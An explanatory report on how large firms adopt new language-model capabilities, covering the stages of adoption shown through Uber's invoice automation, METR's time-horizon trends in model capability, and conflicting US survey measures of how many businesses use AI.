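# How Quickly Large Organisations Put New Language-Model Capabilities to Work, and Why Releases Outpace Integration

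## What it means for a large firm to adopt a new AI capability

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, computer code or other output in reply to a written request. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly, then trains it further to follow instructions. The same model can summarise a contract, translate a letter or pick the total out of a bill. Businesses took up such models in large numbers after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which lets people use a language model through a chat window. Since then OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and their competitors have released new models every few weeks or months. Large companies change far more slowly, and may need a year or more to alter how they handle a single kind of work. Economists, managers and AI developers disagree about how long this delay is and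 what causes it, partly because they use "adoption" to mean different things.

A model release happens when a developer makes a new model available to customers or adds a function to an existing one, such as the ability to search files. Customers may use the model through a chat application, by downloading it, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a company's own software send requests to the model. A release may bring new capabilities. A capability is something a model can do under test conditions, whether or not anybody uses it for that.

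An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task of several steps. In OpenAI's example, a worker can ask a chatbot how to prepare a presentation, or ask an agent to gather the material from several places and draft it. According to *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey's yearly survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), an agent also plans those steps on its own. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the technology publication Every in May 2025 that useful agents must be able to change things in other systems as well as look things up. A company can hand out a chatbot with little more than logins, but it has to decide which of its systems an agent may access before the agent can do much.

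### Five stages, followed through a supplier's invoice

A report that a firm has adopted an AI capability can mean any of five things: the capability exists; employees have access, meaning they are allowed and able to use a tool that offers it; some of them use it; the firm has integrated it, so that the model is a regular part of how a piece of work gets done and can reach the data and systems the work requires; or the firm gains from it in money, time or quality. Supplier invoices are a good example for telling these apart, because every large firm processes them and there are published accounts of language models doing the job.

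When a supplier sends a bill, somebody copies its number, date, amounts and individual lines into the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the software that holds a company's orders, accounts and payments. Somebody else approves the bill and the money goes out. In an engineering article of April 2025, the ride-hailing company Uber explained why this was hard in practice. Its bills came from thousands of suppliers in more than 25 languages, some were scanned or handwritten, and each had 15 to 20 items to capture besides the lines. Software robots already did part of the work, but staff had to write new rules for new formats.

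Uber could test whether the capability existed. Its engineers took a year of past invoices, for which staff had already typed in the answers, trained several freely available models on 90% of them and kept 10% for the test. One of the models, Google's Flan-T5, got more than 90% of the header fields (invoice number, date and so on) right. It also did well on the first line of a bill but much worse from the second line onward, and the training led to invented entries. The company chose OpenAI's GPT-4, which, without any such training, did slightly worse on the header but better on the lines. An older and smaller model could therefore already handle the header, and GPT-4's improvement was on the lines.

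A firm gains access to an AI capability through contracts, permissions and logins. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's customer records by OpenAI economists and outside academics, dates a firm's adoption from the week it takes up ChatGPT Enterprise, a paid workspace that the firm administers centrally. The study includes weeks when nobody used the workspace, counting them as zero use. By its definition, a firm has adopted ChatGPT even in a week when nobody uses it and clerks still type in invoices by hand.

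Use begins when one of those clerks pastes a Polish invoice into the chat window and copies the answer into the accounting form. This may save ten minutes, but the firm may never learn of it, and the method is lost when the clerk leaves. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper on American businesses, documents workers who use AI in their tasks at firms that have not formally adopted it, and firms that have adopted it without their workers using it in their tasks. A firm can be in the second group if its invoice software calls the model but nobody in the accounts department opens a chatbot. Firms therefore don't always go through the five stages in order. People can also use a product without using all its capabilities. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that 19% of the people who used ChatGPT Enterprise in a given month had never tried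 its data analysis tool.

Most of what Uber had to build was integration. Its software collects emails and PDF files from the ticketing system, cleans up poor scans and turns the images into text. GPT-4 then extracts the fields. Other software applies the company's business rules, a reviewer compares the extracted data with the original side by side on screen, and the approved record goes to the ERP system for payment. The language model performs only one of these steps, and it was no use to the accounts department until the others were in place. Many firms are at an earlier stage. OpenAI found that about one in four of its enterprise customers had not switched on the connectors that give its models secure access to company data.

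By Uber's own figures, manual processing halved, average handling time per invoice fell by 70% and the work cost 25–30% less. The company does not explain why it saved much less money than time, though presumably the reviewers, the new software and the model's fees account for some of the difference. Because overall accuracy was 90%, Uber kept the reviewers and planned to drop them only for types of invoice on which the system had a perfect record. The gains to individuals and to their firms can differ even more. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 80% of respondents who used AI in their own jobs thought it had made them more productive, while 37% of respondents could attribute any of their organisation's operating profit to it.

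Other firms have moved at quite different speeds on the same task. Deloitte's *Hands off the task, eyes on the outcome* describes a system the consulting firm sold to a global consumer-products company. Before it brought in AI agents, the client standardised its procedures, then upgraded its ERP system and added software robots, but still had trouble with its invoices. According to Deloitte, the agents then took 92% of invoices from receipt to approval or rejection without human interaction. Deloitte also writes that its own staff review and verify the agent's recommendations, but does not explain how this fits with the 92% figure.

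A car manufacturer in Roland Berger's *Boosting efficiency in accounts payable* (2026) was at an earlier stage. Its roughly 50 European legal entities used different ERP systems and had no common view of what invoice processing cost them. The consultancy calculated that the company could cut the time it spent on manual processing by 24%, partly through measures that need no language model, such as having the buyer issue the invoice. The saving was still only potential when the article came out in August 2026, more than three years after GPT-4's release.

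### The adoption lag

The adoption lag is the time between a capability becoming available and a firm using it productively. If T₁ to T₅ are the dates at which a firm reaches the five stages, the lag is T₄ − T₁, the time from the capability's existence to its integration. But five dates give ten possible intervals, and writers on the subject use "adoption lag" for several of them.

In a hypothetical example, a model that can process a firm's invoices is released in January 2025. Employees get logins in April, and some clerks are using them by June. The invoice system goes into regular use in March 2026, and in December 2026 the finance department can show a saving. Counting from the release, the firm took three months to provide access, 14 to integrate the model and 23 to show a gain. Counting from purchase to first use gives only two months, and on that measure the firm could honestly be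 called quick.

Real cases are harder to date. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Uber published its results in April 2025, so the lag was at most 25 months. It may have been much shorter, because Uber does not say when regular use began. Uber also refers to "GPT-4 models" in the plural, and OpenAI kept releasing new versions under that name into 2024. If one of those later versions was the first to handle the invoice lines well enough, the lag should be measured from that version's release.

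Sources on adoption rates also differ on when a firm counts as having adopted AI, and on which firms are large. The Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of American businesses every two weeks, asking whether each one used AI in the previous two weeks. The title of the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) calls firms with as few as 20 employees large, but the top size class in the article is firms with at least 250 employees, which is the usual meaning of a large firm in this survey. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". It now covers any business function, so a firm whose marketing team drafts advertisements with a chatbot can answer yes. A yes is evidence that a firm uses AI, but gives little indication of how far the firm has integrated it.

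In McKinsey's survey, Tinkoff and colleagues define a large organisation as one with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Assuming $300,000 of revenue per employee, that means about 3,300 people, so many firms that the Census Bureau counts as large fall below McKinsey's threshold. The McKinsey figures count the answers of individual respondents, 595 of them from large organisations in 2026, and are not a census of firms. The test for using AI has also loosened. In 2017 an organisation had to use it in a core part of the business or at scale, but in 2026 regular use in one function is enough. A separate question sorts organisations into those that are experimenting, those that are piloting (running a limited trial before deciding on general use) and those that are scaling. Scaling is the closest the survey comes to measuring integration, though a tool can spread through a company without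 changing how any particular job gets done.

The records behind the study by Chatterji and colleagues leave out personal accounts, other suppliers' products and anything that runs through the API. A company whose only use of a language model was an invoice system calling it through the API would not appear in them, even if the system was used daily and saved money.

### Capability overhang

People in the industry use "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what models can do and what people use them for. In 2022, AI researchers were using the term in an earlier sense, for abilities hidden inside a model that nobody had yet thought to test for. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used it in this earlier sense in March 2023, in a remark quoted by Willison (2023). He said that when GPT-4 was released, neither OpenAI nor its partners "have a clue" about the full extent of what it could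 do or how it could be misused. If that is right, the first of the five stages has no firm date, since a model may have an ability for months before anyone finds it.

By May 2025 Scott was using "capability overhang" to describe a shortfall in products. He told Every that the industry was not making full use of the models' reasoning and had to close the gap between what the models could do and what it delivered to users. In December, GeekWire reported, he told start-up founders that there was a "gigantic capability overhang" and that they should stop waiting for better models. His example was ChatGPT, whose underlying model was already "pretty old" when it launched. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote in the same month of a "model overhang". The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* explains this as capability that stays untapped until people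 find the right instructions, extra training or uses for it.

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) extended the idea to customers' results, defining the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them. *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing* (Estrada, 2026) reports the views of Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, that January after the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. Friar thought that most companies used powerful tools in a shallow way, and that wider deployment depended on returns, clean data and simpler systems. In three years, the missing effort had shifted from researchers looking for capabilities to customers changing how they work.

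These executives sell the models, or products built on them. Estrada puts OpenAI's recurring revenue at $2 billion in 2023 and more than $20 billion in 2025, and quotes Friar as saying that a stock-market listing was "a question of when". The customer-side version of the overhang suits such a company because it implies that customers should use more of the product. When OpenAI published its enterprise report in December 2025, it stated that the main constraint was no longer the models' performance but organisations' readiness, and it ended the announcement by inviting companies to get in touch. Its evidence for the gap has a similar slant. OpenAI reports that power users consume seven times as much "thinking power" as typical users, but this measures use of the computing that OpenAI sells and doesn't show how much value anyone got from it.

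Scott may be right despite his commercial interest, and he has also drawn a conclusion that is less helpful to a seller. In a June 2026 talk, summarised in Microsoft's *Five ways we're confusing AI capability and AI reality*, he warned developers against assuming that better models would bring fast deployment everywhere, and said that the problems of old systems, organisation and trust would not go away as models grew. Whether the shortfall lies mainly in the firms or in the tools is still disputed.

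The lag is the time firms take to put a new capability to work. The overhang is the gap, at a given moment, between what models can do and what firms use them for, so it depends on how fast models improve as well as how fast firms adopt them. In a simplified case where the length of task a model can complete doubles every d months, and firms put each capability to work L months after it appears, models can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as those firms use them for. With a lag of 18 months and a doubling every six months, the ratio is eight. If the doubling time falls to three months and the lag stays the same, the ratio becomes 64.

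## How fast new models and capabilities arrive

An AI developer can announce a new model, a new version of a model it already sells, or a new function in a product. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was a new model. GPT-5.2 was a new version, which can change the results of work that a firm already gives to the old one. A connector that lets ChatGPT search a company's files is a product function, which lets employees do more with the model without changing the model itself. In December 2025 OpenAI said it released "a new feature or capability roughly every three days", which is about 120 a year. It did not list what it counted, but nearly all of them must have been product functions and new versions rather than new models.

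### Release dates

New models and versions are easier to count. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, keeps one independent record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and adds a dated entry when it has measured another public model. The testing takes at least one to two weeks and publication can take much longer, so METR's dates are later than the release dates. METR's reports on its pre-release tests of Anthropic models give more recent dates. METR (2026) published its findings on Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

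| Company | Models, with METR's dates | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (6 Aug 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 Nov), GPT-5.2 (4 Feb 2026), GPT-5.3-Codex (20 Feb), GPT-5.4 (10 Apr) | 62 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 (6 Aug 2025), Sonnet 4.5 (30 Sep), Opus 4.5 (19 Dec), Opus 4.6 (20 Feb 2026), Mythos Preview (8 May), Mythos 5 (9 Jun), Mythos 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Mythos 5.2 (9 Nov) | 58 days |
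| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (3 Feb 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro (15 Apr) | 71 days (one interval) |

OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model or version about every two months. METR's delays distort these averages very little, because an average depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of models. If METR's delay was a month longer for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5, OpenAI's average would be off by about a week. Delays could distort Google's average much more. The table leaves out gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that METR added on the same day as GPT-5. Without it, METR's log from August 2025 to mid-April 2026 has 11 models from the three companies, one every 25 days. The true pace was faster, since METR does not measure every model. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement.

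Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at two and a half months, but by METR's dates it was two. The next model may also exist well before the public can use it. METR recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, one day after it published its findings on Opus 5.5 and nearly seven weeks before its findings on Mythos 5.2 came out. It thought Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1", another Anthropic model, on tasks whose results a tester can verify. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text, and METR approved the final wording. An increase of 0.1 in a version number can therefore mean a large improvement or a small one.

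### What a time horizon is

METR measures improvement by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The time horizon reflects how difficult a task is, not how long the model works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR hires experienced professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times and a program scores the attempts. Finally METR fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve in a form equivalent to

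ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and a and b are numbers that METR estimates for each model. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(a/b).

The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. In August 2025 METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes with 50% success, but tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, noted that the figure was only 25 minutes for 80% success. The odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 between those two lengths, so on the fitted curve each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds by a little over 40%. Most firms would require a success rate above 80% from a system that runs unattended.

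METR also acknowledges that its tasks differ from most office work. They are self-contained, each has a clear test of success, and most are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, since someone who already knows the project would be quicker. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it.

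### How fast the horizon grows

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster in recent years, but how much faster depends on the tasks used to measure it. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision, enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones. The models were largely the same, so most of the difference came from the choice of tasks.

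On LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's numbers to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons were less robust. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, accept the exponential trend but doubt that every tenfold rise in horizon represents the same amount of progress. They found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes progress from GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, look more dramatic than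 it was. It matters less for the models of 2026, whose horizons are well past half an hour.

Those models' horizons are also hard to measure. Cotra, who works at METR, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She did not take the figure literally. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

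METR needed harder tasks and reported on them in November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) ends "and are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart. The new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. Growth continued to be exponential on tasks with a checkable result.

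### Work that needs judgement

Models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works well for code and mathematics. This method is harder to apply to tasks where nobody can quickly judge the answer, such as choosing a research direction.

METR included tasks of this sort in the November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 have improved at test design, and METR placed them "borderline above the bar", against "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This seems slightly inconsistent with finding none of the designs useful, unless the bar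 is lower than usefulness. When METR tested Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, but on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first.

Companies that sell the models see a similar gap in their own offices. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that the strongest model available on 1 September would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. Naam found this to be 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the horizon for Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

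The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets the best model from any company against the models that OpenAI's and Google's own staff use. When Naam compared like with like, the ratios dropped to 33 and 41. The 26.7 hours is also an extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and not a METR measurement. But a factor of 33 is still far larger than the 2.3 that ErnestScribbler got from a systematic error in the human times. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found a gap. Epoch AI, which produces the index, tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

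### What happens to the horizon during a project

The formula for the capability overhang, 2^(L/d), also gives the growth of the horizon during a project, if L is the project's length and d the doubling time. METR's estimates give a range of answers:

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019, original tasks | 196 days | 1.9× | 3.6× |
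| Models since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 2.6× | 6.9× |
| Models since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 3.2× | 10× |
| Models since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 4.1× | 17× |

A doubling time of 109 days, or 3.6 months, is a reasonable middle figure for recent models. At that rate the horizon roughly triples during a six-month project and grows tenfold during a year-long one. Two models from the release table are consistent with the six-month figure. Suppose a firm planned a system around the newly released GPT-5 in August 2025 and opened it to staff in late February 2026. METR's revised estimate of GPT-5's horizon is 3 hours 34 minutes. By late February Opus 4.6 was available, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, about 3.4 times as long, though both estimates are very uncertain. At the pace of the past year, the firm's own supplier would also have released about three new versions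 during the project, and the three companies together about seven.

A horizon describes the length of a single task, and most firms have a great many short ones. Switching to the newer model would therefore not have made the firm's project 3.4 times as valuable, nor would a year's project become ten times as valuable. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour arithmetic problems, which don't require a model with a thousand-hour horizon because they are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A clerk processes an invoice in minutes, so once a model reads invoices well, a longer horizon adds little to that job. The scanning, business rules and human review that Uber had to build around its model cost as much as before.

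A hypothetical department might spend 60% of its working time on tasks of up to an hour, 25% on tasks of one to ten hours and 15% on longer ones. If the model's horizon rises tenfold, from one hour to ten, the share of work within reach grows by a factor of only 1.4, from 60% to 85%. This counts a task as within reach even if the model fails at it half the time.

In the pilot behind *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and eight hours of working time to make a machine-learning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was one task with a numerical score, the kind of work on which models do best. A firm would probably gain less where staff spend much of the day in meetings or waiting for approval.

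A better model can also be much more useful than its test scores suggest. At Uber, GPT-4 did better than the engineers' own trained models only on the line items of invoices, but that was enough for the company to build on it. For a firm in that position, a modest improvement in the right place decides whether the project works, and an improvement that arrives halfway through helps only if the firm can still change models.

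## How many large firms use AI, according to surveys

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys for the Federal Reserve Board and found four different rates of AI use at the end of 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey, 18% of firms said they used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, 41% of workers said they used generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, for their jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior executives in its Survey of Business Uncertainty. By their answers, 54% of the labour force worked at firms that used language models and 78% at firms that used AI of some kind.

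### Counting firms and counting workers

Most American firms are small, but most American employees work for large ones. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and account for 56.2% of employment, while firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms and 26.6% of employment. The Census Bureau's 18% counts every firm once, so it mainly describes businesses with a handful of staff. An employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers. If firm i has nᵢ workers, and aᵢ is 1 when the firm uses AI and 0 when it doesn't, the rate is

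Σ nᵢaᵢ / Σ nᵢ

Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged more recent Census figures for each size of firm across six successive surveys up to 4 October 2026. As a worked example, the table shows these rates alongside Allen's shares of firms and employment.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
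| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

The 22.6% is the unweighted average of Willison's rates for the four smallest size classes. Weighting each rate by the size class's share of firms gives 23% for the whole economy, and weighting by its share of employment gives 34%. Firms with 250 or more employees contribute less than half a percentage point to the 23% and about 23 points to the 34%.

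This calculation treats a firm with 300 employees and one with 300,000 alike, so it understates the effect of weighting if the very largest firms use AI more than others in their class. The Census Bureau's own calculation produced a wider gap, so they probably do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

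An employment-weighted rate measures the share of workers whose employers report using AI, not the share who use it themselves. If ten people in the marketing department of a company with 100,000 staff use a chatbot, and the company reports using AI, all 100,000 count towards the rate.

### Why executives report so much more use

Allen thought the results probably varied mainly because the surveys sampled and weighted firms differently. The Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate, published later that spring, makes this look doubtful.

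| Rate | Survey | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Census Bureau | Firms using any AI, each counted once |
| 32% | Census Bureau | Firms using any AI, weighted by employment |
| 54% | Atlanta Fed | Firms using language models, weighted by employment |
| 78% | Atlanta Fed | Firms using any AI, weighted by employment |

Weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the lowest and highest rates of AI use. The other 46 must come from differences in who answered and how they understood the question.

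About half of those 46 points depend on the definition of AI. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for processing data or images. It counted a firm as an AI user if it had any of them, so a factory with assembly-line robots and no chatbot could be among the 78%. For language models, the figure to compare with other surveys is 54%.

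The Atlanta Fed's rate for language models alone is 22 points above the Census Bureau's rate for all AI, and this gap is harder to explain. The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks, so a firm that used a model last month may answer no. A list of named technologies may also remind people of uses that a single yes-or-no question does not. Allen suggests that firms may still take the Census question to mean substantial use, since the Bureau originally designed it to leave out trivial uses.

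The surveys also differ in who responds. Anyone at a firm may fill in the Census form, and in late 2025 about 10–11% answered that they did not know whether the firm used AI. Even if all of those firms used it, the 18% would rise only to 29%. Economists who analysed the Atlanta Fed's questions argue that executives should know more about their own firms. But Allen notes that senior leaders may now feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, whereas soon after ChatGPT's release they may have felt pressure not to report it because firms worried about security.

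The disagreement extends to large firms. Even if every smaller firm used AI, the 78% could be right only if at least 61% of the people employed by firms with 250 or more employees worked for one that uses it. The Census Bureau's rate for firms of that size was about 30% in early 2026. Allen recommends using the Census survey for the share of businesses that use AI and treating the Atlanta Fed's figure as a good upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work.

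Workers' own answers suggest that the Census Bureau is missing some AI use. One of the supplementary questions the Bureau added to its survey that winter asked whether workers used AI in their tasks. They did so in 23% of firms, or 41% when firms are weighted by employment. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI themselves. The Bureau's weighted figure should be well above that, because it counts every worker at a firm with even one user. Either the people who answer for firms don't know what their colleagues are doing, or workers overstate their use.

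Much of this use is also light. In the November 2025 survey, 35% of workers had used generative AI at least once in the previous week, but only 12% had used it every day. The news site TechInformed reports that the share of workers who used AI on the job had reached 43% by January and February 2026.

Payments also give a measure of AI use. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a platform that handles companies' spending. Ramp's customers are not a representative sample, so "all businesses" is too strong. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives Ramp's rate for that month as 55.9%, when the Census rate was about 24%. Ramp counts a customer as an adopter if it made any payment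 to an AI supplier during the month, which leaves out free tools and includes unused subscriptions.

### The Census Bureau's survey

Only the Census survey covers the whole economy with enough firms to follow each size class every few weeks. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees and replaces the whole sample each year. It divides the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and invites one panel every two weeks, so each business receives the questions every 12 weeks. The survey excludes farms, railways, religious organisations and government bodies.

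The survey is voluntary. About 10% of firms responded during the AI supplement, or roughly 117,000 businesses. The Bureau adjusts for this by giving more weight to respondents from states, sectors and size classes where few firms answered, but its top size class covers all firms with 20 or more employees. If large firms that use AI are more likely to reply than large firms that don't, the adjustment will not correct for it.

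Each survey round also includes few large firms. Allen counted about 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025, 2.2% of them from firms with at least 250 employees. With only about 440 such firms, a rate of 40% has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points in either direction. Six successive surveys cover each panel once and include about 2,600 large firms, which reduces the margin to about two points. This is a good reason to prefer Willison's averages to the result of a single fortnight.

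In November 2025 the Bureau began asking firms about AI use in any business function, not only in producing goods or services, and the share of all firms reporting use went from about 10% to about 17%. Allen calculates that reported use rose by 47% in professional services, where the product is often a document, and by 159% in manufacturing.

Among firms with at least 250 employees, the rate rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026. The new wording may have affected large firms so much because they have more departments that produce nothing for sale. A federal shutdown stopped the survey between 1 October and 13 November, so some of the rise may be real growth. Growth in those weeks can explain very little of the seven-point jump in the rate for all firms, however, because that rate had grown by only 3.9 points over the whole preceding year.

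Joining the two series would badly overstate how fast firms took up AI that winter. The older series could also be misleading by itself. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". The rate for the largest size class had fallen from about 14% to 12% over the summer, but the dip did not last.

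Under the broader wording, the share of large firms using AI has risen. The U.S. Census Bureau put it at 37% in May 2026 for firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 32% for firms with 100 to 249 employees and just under 20% nationally. By early October, Willison's average for the largest class was 40.7%, about ten points higher than a little over eight months earlier. At its average interval of 58 days, Anthropic would have released four models or versions in that time. If AI use among large firms keeps growing at the same pace, half of them will be using it by about May 2027.

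The most recent national figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a compilation of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied. The rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The Bureau changed the question again from 19 October, because an executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The survey now asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" and added that this was formerly known as AI. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so any confusion over the new name had no visible effect on the national rate.

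### What firms planned and what they did

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares these expectations with reported use six months later. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently about as fast. According to TechInformed, firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were.

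The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary of the same research, gives an average error of less than two percentage points. An error of that size can still be large relative to the rates, which were low for most of the period. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024) put use at 3.7% of firms in September 2023 and 5.4% in February 2024, when a two-point error would have been around half the rate. The errors also varied widely between industries. Firms in finance and professional services, two of the sectors that use AI most, underestimated how much their use would grow by the second quarter of 2026.

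A correct forecast of the total also doesn't show that individual firms kept to their plans. If 2% of firms dropped their plans and another 2% adopted AI without having planned to, the total would still match the forecast. A firm can also fulfil a plan to use AI by buying a few chatbot subscriptions. The comparison therefore gives some evidence that firms now know when they will start using AI, but almost none about whether they can predict how long integration will take.

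### How much of the business uses it

The supplementary questions ran from November 2025 to February 2026 and covered 15 business functions, such as finance, human resources and customer service. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of these firms), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common.

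Most of these firms are small, and a shop with six employees may barely have more than three functions, so the 57% is weak evidence that large firms keep AI in a few departments. In McKinsey's survey, whose respondents mostly work for much larger organisations than the typical American firm, 56% reported AI use in three or more functions, up from 51% a year earlier. AI use also rises steeply with size among the largest firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 50–60% of very large firms in the information, finance and professional services sectors used AI.

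Workers used generative AI for fairly basic tasks. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, where workers used it, they wrote or edited text with it in 85% of cases, searched for information or technical help in 50%, and analysed documents in 47%. In 65% of firms, use was limited to three or fewer kinds of task. ChatGPT could already draft and edit text when it appeared in 2022, so the most common use of generative AI in American firms at the start of 2026 depended very little on models released since then.

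Two-thirds of the firms that used AI used it only to help workers with existing tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced a small number.

### Agents in the largest companies

McKinsey's survey provides the most direct evidence on companies far above the Census Bureau's threshold of 250 employees. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online between 4 May and 8 June 2026, and weighted the answers by each country's share of world output. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 54% said their organisation was scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third of respondents from smaller organisations.

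The change since 2025 was largest for agents. Forty per cent of respondents from the $1 billion group said their organisations were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. In smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. The $1 billion group had 595 respondents, which gives the 40% a margin of error of about four points, so the 13-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

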